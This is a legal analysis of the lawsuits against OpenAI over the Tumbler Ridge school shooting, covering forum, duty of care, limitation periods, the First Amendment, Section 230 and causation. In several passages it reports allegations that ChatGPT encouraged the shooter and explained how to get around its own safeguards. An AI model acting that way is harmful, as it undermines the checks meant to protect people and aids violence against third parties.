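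OpenAI's two arguments are still hard to reconcile. In Ontario, it gave much more weight to where it had acted than to where Canadians had felt the effects. If Judge Corley reasoned that way, she would keep the negligence claim, because the alleged decision not to call the police was made in San Francisco.

The families can point this out, but OpenAI's argument in Ontario probably won't bind it in San Francisco. US courts sometimes stop a party from contradicting what it said in an earlier case, a rule called judicial estoppel. As the US Supreme Court explained in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), courts usually apply the rule only if the earlier court accepted the party's argument. The Ontario courts rejected OpenAI's, and OpenAI can now cite that ruling as evidence that people can sue it in Canada.

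### Would OpenAI owe the victims a duty of care?

Canadian courts don't yet seem to have decided whether a chatbot company owes a duty to people whom a user attacks. To decide whether a new kind of duty exists, they use the Anns/Cooper test, named after an English case from 1977 and a Canadian one from 2001. A judge asks:

1. Have courts already recognised a duty in this kind of relationship, or one very like it? If so, the judge can usually stop there.
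2. Could the defendant reasonably have foreseen harm to someone like the plaintiff, and was their relationship close enough to make a duty fair? Lawyers call this closeness "proximity".
3. Are there wider reasons not to impose a duty, such as the effect on other people or the risk of unlimited liability?

The plaintiff has to establish foreseeability and proximity, and the defendant then has to justify any exception on policy grounds.

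The Canadian case, *Cooper v. Hobart*, came from B.C. and resembles this one. Mary Cooper was one of about 3,000 investors who had lent money through a mortgage broker that collapsed. She said the provincial regulator had known about the broker's misconduct and should have suspended its licence or warned investors much sooner. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the regulator owed her no duty, because it served the public as a whole and had no close relationship with individual investors. OpenAI could argue that it had no close relationship with people in Tumbler Ridge either. But Cooper's loss was financial, and courts are more willing to find a duty when someone suffers physical harm.

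Canadian law also doesn't normally require people to protect strangers from somebody else. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove home drunk from a New Year's party and hit another car, paralysing 18-year-old Zoe Childs. The Supreme Court held that the party's hosts owed her no duty. It contrasted them with bars, which profit from selling alcohol and can owe a duty to other road users.

The families would compare OpenAI to the bar because it makes money from ChatGPT, watches for dangerous use and can cut users off. If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, OpenAI also did more than fail to act. OpenAI would answer that a bar's staff can see a drunk customer heading for a car, whereas its reviewers saw only text. It would also say that it did cut the shooter off by closing the account, but this argument would be weaker if OpenAI also told the shooter how to open another one.

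To decide whether the harm was foreseeable, the court would look closely at what the reviewers read. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers took an unlocked car from a garage in Ontario and crashed it, and one of them suffered a severe brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the garage owed the injured teenager no duty of care, because the evidence did not show that it should have expected a thief to drive dangerously and hurt someone. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have much better evidence of foreseeability if, as they allege, reviewers recognised a threat of serious violence and said so.

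Proximity would be harder to establish. The plaintiffs would have a stronger argument if the flagged chats identified a school, a town or particular people. In *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto* (1998), an Ontario judge held the police liable for not warning women about a serial rapist, partly because officers knew he attacked women in a small area whose apartments he could enter by the balcony. Police have duties that a software company doesn't, but the case shows that members of the public can be identifiable potential victims when the danger is fairly specific.

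Both sides could also use *Smith v. Jones* (1999), another B.C. case. A psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer learned that the accused planned to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court let the psychiatrist disclose this despite legal privilege, saying that judges should consider how clear, serious and imminent a danger is. OpenAI could cite the ruling to support its own requirement that a risk be imminent and credible. The families could reply that if even legal privilege has exceptions for public safety, a chatbot user's privacy must have them too. But the court did not decide when someone has a duty to warn.

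OpenAI's best policy argument is that a duty would push chatbot companies to read more private conversations and report too many harmless people. The families could ask for a rule that applied only after staff had reviewed a conversation and found a serious threat. That would remove much of the problem, although a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations.

The claim would probably get past an early attempt to dismiss it, since B.C. judges let a novel claim go ahead if it has a reasonable prospect of success. OpenAI also couldn't rely on the First Amendment in B.C., as it is trying to do in San Francisco. It's much harder to predict whether the families would win at trial.

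### How long would the plaintiffs have to sue in B.C.?

B.C.'s *Limitation Act* generally gives an adult two years to sue from when they knew or should have known they had a claim against the defendant. News about the shooter's account came out later in February 2026, so some adults might have a few days or weeks more than two years from the shooting. Relying on that extra time would be unwise, so the safe deadline is 10 February 2028.

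Children have longer to sue because the two-year period normally starts when they turn 19, the age of majority in B.C. Maya Gebala was 12 when the shooter wounded her, so she should have until at least 2034. A defendant can start the two-year period earlier by sending a formal notice to the child's parent or guardian and to the Public Guardian and Trustee, a provincial official who protects children's legal interests. Parents suing over a child's death do not get this extra time.

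If Judge Corley dismissed the cases in the next few months, everybody would have time to sue in B.C. A late dismissal is the bigger risk, because suing in California doesn't by itself pause the deadline for suing in B.C. If she kept the cases, OpenAI might not be able to appeal that decision until after a trial, and the Ninth Circuit might not rule until after February 2028.

The adults can protect themselves by filing in B.C. before the deadline and asking the court there to pause those claims. They would normally have a year to serve the papers on OpenAI, and a judge can extend that. But OpenAI would then tell Judge Corley that the plaintiffs themselves had cases in B.C.

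### What could Judge Corley make OpenAI promise?

A US judge who sends a case abroad can attach conditions, most commonly that the defendant accept the foreign court's jurisdiction and not argue that the plaintiffs sued too late. In *Piper*, the American manufacturers agreed to both before a US court dismissed the Scottish families' case.

A promise to accept jurisdiction would save the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs a lot of time, even though they would probably win a dispute about it. The Ontario publishers sued in 2024 and were still fighting over jurisdiction two years later. A promise from Altman would matter even more, because he could argue that his connection to British Columbia is much weaker than the company's.

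A third kind of condition concerns evidence. Judge Corley could require OpenAI to bring its current employees to B.C. and to hand over the documents it would have had to produce in California. She could also let the plaintiffs use in B.C. whatever they had already obtained through US discovery.

Judges sometimes add a right to return, which lets the plaintiffs revive the American case if the foreign court refuses to hear it or the defendant breaks a promise. The federal appeals court in New Orleans requires this, but the Ninth Circuit doesn't. A judge can achieve a similar result by pausing the case instead of dismissing it. California's state courts often consider that option, and Justia's *Fox Factory, Inc. v. Superior Court* summarises an example involving B.C. A B.C. man hurt while mountain biking in Canada had sued a Californian maker of bicycle parts, and an appeals court told the trial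 judge to reconsider her refusal to dismiss or pause the case.

None of these conditions would raise the damages available in B.C. or settle whether OpenAI owed a duty. Aircraft makers have sometimes agreed not to contest liability after a crash if the case goes abroad, which leaves only the amount of compensation to decide. OpenAI is very unlikely to agree to that, because it denies that it had any duty to call the police.

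Neither MLex nor Weichel reports that OpenAI made any promises in its forum motion, but a short news story could easily leave them out. Defendants normally make such promises in the motion or in a statement filed with it. OpenAI may have offered at least to accept B.C.'s jurisdiction, because its motion would be weak without that offer.

Judge Corley wouldn't automatically have to impose conditions. In *Leetsch v. Freedman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit said that a judge can be required to impose them if there is good reason to doubt that a party will cooperate with the foreign court. It later criticised the judge in *Carijano* for sending the case to Peru without conditions.

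The families could point out, as a reason for doubt, that in October OpenAI challenged the B.C. privacy commissioner's order for documents. The commissioner's office had first asked the company for information, according to The Canadian Press. Attorney General Niki Sharma has also said that OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel.

Companies often challenge regulators' orders, though, and OpenAI is entitled to ask a judge whether the commissioner's order goes too far. It may also have had privacy reasons for not giving the chats to a government that was preparing to sue it. But OpenAI has now contested jurisdiction in Ontario and a demand for documents in B.C., and that is enough to justify asking for its promises in writing.

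### What usually happens after a dismissal?

The best-known evidence on what happens to cases after these dismissals comes from *Forum Non Conveniens in America and England*, a 1987 paper by David Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas. He tried to trace every reported international case that US courts had dismissed under the doctrine from 1947 through 1984, and lawyers gave him information on 85 of them. One of the 55 personal injury cases and two of the 30 commercial cases had gone to trial in a foreign court.

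Those numbers don't quite prove that a dismissal effectively ends the claim, though people often cite them as proof. Most lawsuits never reach trial, wherever they are filed. In the mid-1980s only about one federal civil case in 20 did, which isn't far above the 3.5% in Robertson's study (three of 85). A better measure would compare what the plaintiffs recovered with what they would have received in the United States, but that requires guessing the results of trials that never happened. Robertson also relied on what lawyers were willing to tell him, and those whose cases had gone badly may have been keener to answer.

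The survey is also about 40 years old and covers countries with very different courts. Nobody seems to have repeated it on a similar scale. Later researchers have mostly studied how often judges dismiss cases rather than what the plaintiffs do next.

Some plaintiffs do sue again abroad. After US courts dismissed a pollution case against the oil company Texaco so that it could be heard in Ecuador, the plaintiffs sued Chevron, which had bought Texaco, in an Ecuadorian court. They won a judgment in 2011, which Ecuador's highest court later set at US$9.5 billion. A New York judge then found that their lawyers had obtained it through fraud and bribery, and the plaintiffs have struggled to collect anything.

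When Judge Keenan sent the Bhopal cases to India in 1986, he required Union Carbide to accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, give up any argument based on time limits, pay any fair judgment and follow US discovery rules. The appeals court removed the last two conditions. It thought India's courts should decide how to gather evidence, and that binding only Union Carbide to the US rules was unfair. The litigation ended in a settlement.

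India's government then sought more than US$3 billion in an Indian court. In February 1989, before any trial on liability, it settled with Union Carbide for US$470 million. Most victims waited until the 1990s for payment. The settlement fund eventually compensated more than 570,000 people. The standard award for an injury was initially 25,000 rupees, worth less than US$1,000 at the time.

B.C. would be a far better place to sue than India was for the victims of Bhopal. Its courts would have 41 suits to handle, compared with hundreds of thousands of claims in India, and the plaintiffs already have a Vancouver law firm. For Maya Gebala, whose care alone could cost millions, a dismissal would probably mean a delay and a smaller award. The parents of the children who died would have much less reason to sue again, because the Family Compensation Act offers them so little. Their only realistic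 chance of compensation would probably be a settlement covering all the families, and OpenAI would have less reason to offer a generous one once it no longer faced a California jury.

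## What defences does US law give OpenAI?

Keeping the cases in San Francisco would put the families at a disadvantage, because OpenAI has defences in an American court that it wouldn't have in B.C. The most important is the First Amendment, which OpenAI and Altman relied on in their motion of 18 November, along with the argument that they had no duty to warn the police.

The defendants probably need to win on both the duty to warn and the First Amendment to end the cases. If OpenAI had no duty to warn, the plaintiffs could still sue over how ChatGPT answered the shooter. The First Amendment could defeat that claim, but it is a much weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI should have called the RCMP.

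### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn the police?

In California, people generally don't have to control someone else's behaviour or warn others about it. Most exceptions depend on a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court refused to let three athletes sue the US Olympic Committee over a coach who had sexually abused them. The committee had power over the sport's governing body, but it had no special relationship with the athletes or the coach.

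The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then told staff to take no further steps to detain him. Two months later Poddar killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

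The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

Mark Stacey wants to extend this duty to OpenAI because ChatGPT allegedly played a role like a therapist's. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. McIntyre calls Stacey's 29 October document only a court filing, but it may have been an amended complaint, since a motion to dismiss normally responds to a complaint.

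*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) supports OpenAI's answer. The parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. Doing some of a therapist's work therefore does not by itself impose all of a therapist's duties.

OpenAI's investigators are a better comparison for the therapist than ChatGPT, which Stacey uses, because the duty in *Tarasoff* depended partly on a professional's judgment that a patient was dangerous. One of the September complaints, which Bond quotes, calls the investigators "trained threat-assessment professionals". OpenAI can reply that the investigators had only read the shooter's messages and had no relationship with the shooter.

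The plaintiffs may also need to show that the flagged chats pointed to particular victims. Since 1985, a California statute has limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient threatened "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The California Supreme Court had already set a similar limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a teenager who had threatened to kill an unspecified young child in his neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy who lived nearby. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the local parents or the police.

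*Thompson* may be OpenAI's best precedent on the duty to warn. The plaintiffs can argue that the court was worried about burdening public programmes for releasing offenders, which has little to do with a private company deciding whether to make a phone call. They would have a much better answer if the shooter had mentioned the school or people there. The chats due for release on 8 December may show whether the shooter did so before OpenAI closed the first account.

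OpenAI can also argue that legislators should decide when companies must report users. Federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but has no similar general rule for threats of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring such reports. His argument is a good one for a new law, but OpenAI can use it as evidence that existing law imposed no duty.

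### Did OpenAI take on a duty by reviewing chats?

Someone who had no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court set out when that duty extends to third parties. The defendant must have taken on a service that it should have recognised as necessary for their protection. At least one of three other conditions must also be met: the defendant's carelessness increased the danger, it took over a duty that someone else owed them, or somebody relied on the service.

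The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI scanned chats for violence, had staff review the worst ones and sometimes called the police. Jason Kwon told Bond that OpenAI's teams define "standards and processes for when to report cases to law enforcement". In August 2025, two months after closing the shooter's first account, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to police.

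But people in Tumbler Ridge were no worse off after OpenAI read the chats and did nothing than if it had never read them, and they don't seem to have relied on the company to watch the shooter. OpenAI will also argue that it promised to report only imminent threats and concluded that this wasn't one.

The families allege that OpenAI sent emails explaining how to open a new account. If it closed a dangerous user's account and then told the user how to return, the families can argue that it increased the danger. They would still have to show that the email made a difference, since the user could probably have opened another account without it.

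The product claim doesn't depend on a duty to warn the police. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court let injured bystanders sue over defective products, so the families don't need to have used ChatGPT themselves. But they must persuade Judge Corley that they are suing over a product's design rather than the ideas in its answers.

### Are the chats protected speech?

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as censorship, because ordering someone to pay damages for lawful speech punishes that speech. According to McIntyre, OpenAI argues that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection as books and video games.

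OpenAI has strong precedents for both comparisons. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in the book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that games are protected speech.

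*James v. Meow Media* (2002) is closer to the Tumbler Ridge cases. A 14-year-old killed three students at a school in Paducah, Kentucky, and the victims' parents sued companies whose violent games, films and websites he had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, mainly because the companies couldn't have foreseen the shooting. It also thought holding them liable would raise serious First Amendment problems.

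A game or a book has the same content for every customer, though, and its maker doesn't know which customer is planning an attack. ChatGPT wrote its answers for one person, and OpenAI's staff had allegedly read some of that person's chats and recognised the danger. This difference matters a great deal for anything ChatGPT wrote after that review, but OpenAI says it didn't know about the second account.

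Speech can also lead to liability when it creates a foreseeable physical danger. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced a man's car off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. However, the teenagers were responding to a live broadcast, while the shooting came eight months after OpenAI closed the first account.

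A Maryland murder case gives the plaintiffs another argument. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a hired killer had followed a manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue its publisher for aiding and abetting. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it meant to help criminals, but OpenAI has made no such concession. ChatGPT's reported advice on getting around its own safeguards sounds more like practical help than an exchange of ideas, but the families would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly helped with the attack.

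The US Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to remove the group's supporters from their services. The case concerned a federal terrorism law, but the court relied on general principles that a California judge might find persuasive.

The First Amendment is much less useful against the negligence claim. The shooter's own messages could be enough to show the danger, so the families don't have to prove that anything ChatGPT wrote was wrongful. Courts regularly use people's words as evidence of what they intend to do. OpenAI could argue that a duty to report would make users afraid to speak freely, but that is a better reason to limit the duty than to reject it.

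### How have judges ruled in other chatbot cases?

The most important ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In its motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that courts had dismissed similar suits over music, films, television and video games. It compared its chatbots to the characters players meet in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

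Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output.

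She was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. FIRE, an American free-speech group, supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The case settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling, and Judge Corley doesn't have to follow the earlier judge's decision.

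The First Amendment argument based on users' rights is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases because the user was in Canada. The US Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. OpenAI could still claim that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech, or that large damages would make it restrict what Americans can read.

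OpenAI is using similar defences in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court in Florida that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling there on free speech would be more useful to both sides in San Francisco than one on what OpenAI knew, because in the Tumbler Ridge cases its staff had already flagged and discussed the account.

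In a procedural ruling in the Connecticut murder-suicide case in April, Judge Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. This may help the Tumbler Ridge families, whose allegations about what OpenAI knew are unusually specific.

Courts have also reached different results when people sued over false statements by AI. OpenAI won Mark Walters's case in Georgia in May 2025, partly because the judge found that a reasonable user wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to dismiss a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Neither case is much of a guide to lawsuits over physical violence,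 because defamation law has its own rules on free speech.

California's state courts could soon give Judge Corley better guidance. San Francisco Superior Court is now handling a dozen injury cases against OpenAI together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). At least five involve deaths, including Adam Raine's. A trial judge's ruling there wouldn't bind her, but she would normally follow a California appeals court on whether ChatGPT counts as a product under state law. She would look to the Ninth Circuit and the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, which is a federal question.

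### Does Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Facebook can use it as a defence when someone sues over a user's post. OpenAI doesn't appear to have relied on it in the Tumbler Ridge cases, though it still might.

Section 230 is a poor fit for ChatGPT's answers because it doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped create, even in part, and OpenAI's own system generated those answers. Altman seemed to agree in 2023, when he told a Senate hearing that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, in *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation*, also expects Section 230 to be a weaker defence for AI companies than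 for social media companies.

OpenAI's First Amendment argument would also be awkward to combine with Section 230. To claim First Amendment protection as a speaker, OpenAI has to say that ChatGPT's words are its own, while a Section 230 defence requires it to say that they came from somebody else.

The counterargument is that users help produce the answers. Eric Goldman, the law professor who was sceptical of the Tumbler Ridge suits, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason. Miers, another scholar quoted in the article, thinks it's hard to blame a company with reasonable safeguards when a user deliberately gets around them. That defence would be fair in many cases, but much less fair if ChatGPT itself explained how to get around the safeguards.

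In July 2026, Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen of the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson wrote that courts seemed increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the motion-to-dismiss stage (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026). Many chatbot suits don't involve Section 230, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

Section 230 might fit the negligence claim better, because the shooter wrote the messages that OpenAI flagged. But the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Two men had used a modelling website to find women, whom they drugged and raped. A victim alleged that the site's owner knew about the men and hadn't warned its users. The court let her claim proceed because she wasn't asking the company to remove or edit anything. The Tumbler Ridge families could likewise argue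 that OpenAI could have called the RCMP without removing or editing any messages.

### Would a call have prevented the shooting?

Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, it can argue that the shooter's own decision caused the deaths and that a call wouldn't have prevented them.

The shooter's decision to attack probably doesn't, by itself, protect OpenAI from the negligence claim. Someone with a legal duty to guard against a crime usually can't escape liability on the ground that another person committed it. For example, a therapist in a case like *Tarasoff* couldn't avoid paying damages simply because the patient did the killing.

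It is much harder to show that a call would have worked. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a delivery driver sued the owners of a Los Angeles-area apartment complex after three men attacked her there. She argued that guards or working gates would have protected her. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because she couldn't show that better security would probably have stopped the attack. The Tumbler Ridge families similarly need evidence that a call would probably have changed what happened, not just that it might have.

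Canadian police have powers that could have helped prevent the attack. They can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns when someone's possession of them endangers others, and in urgent cases they can seize them without one. In B.C., they can also take someone to a doctor if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger others. The families will have to show that the chats would probably have led officers to use these powers, and that using them would have stopped the attack. Officers can receive a warning and still let the person go, as they did in *Tarasoff*.

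The eight-month gap could help either side. OpenAI can argue that much happened in that time, including decisions by other people who knew the shooter. The families can answer that a warning would have given the police, doctors and school eight months to act. They may also be able to argue that the gap was shorter, if the second account contained clear signs of an attack and OpenAI should have noticed that account.

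For the claim about ChatGPT's answers, the plaintiffs must show that the chats influenced the decision to attack. OpenAI's response to the Raine family suggests how it would defend itself. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he started using the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could similarly point to the shooter's earlier mental health problems.

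A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still blame the shooter or dispute that the chats made any difference. Judges usually leave such disputes until after discovery, so causation is a greater threat to the families' case at trial than at this stage.

### Which of these defences would OpenAI have in B.C.?

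OpenAI could still deny in B.C. that it had a duty to warn, but the argument would be about foreseeability and proximity instead of California's rules for therapists. It could also dispute causation. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a B.C. case, the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's negligence. The families would therefore face much the same problem proving what the RCMP would have done if warned.

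Canada has no statute equivalent to Section 230, although its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico contains a similar rule for online services. This makes little difference here, because Section 230 is a weak defence for OpenAI even in California.

Free speech is the main difference. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in *RWDSU v. Dolphin Delivery* (1986) that it doesn't apply directly to lawsuits between private parties. Judges consider Charter values when they develop the law of negligence, so OpenAI could argue that a broad duty of care would discourage people from using chatbots freely. But it couldn't ask a B.C. judge to dismiss the product claim on the ground that the Charter protects ChatGPT's answers.

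The First Amendment might still matter after a B.C. trial. If OpenAI refused to pay, the families would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and California courts can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with fundamental public policy. Before dismissing the cases, Judge Corley could reduce that risk by making OpenAI promise to pay any B.C. judgment.

The families would be worst off if the judge kept the cases but applied B.C. law to damages, because they would then face both the First Amendment defence and B.C.'s limits on compensation.
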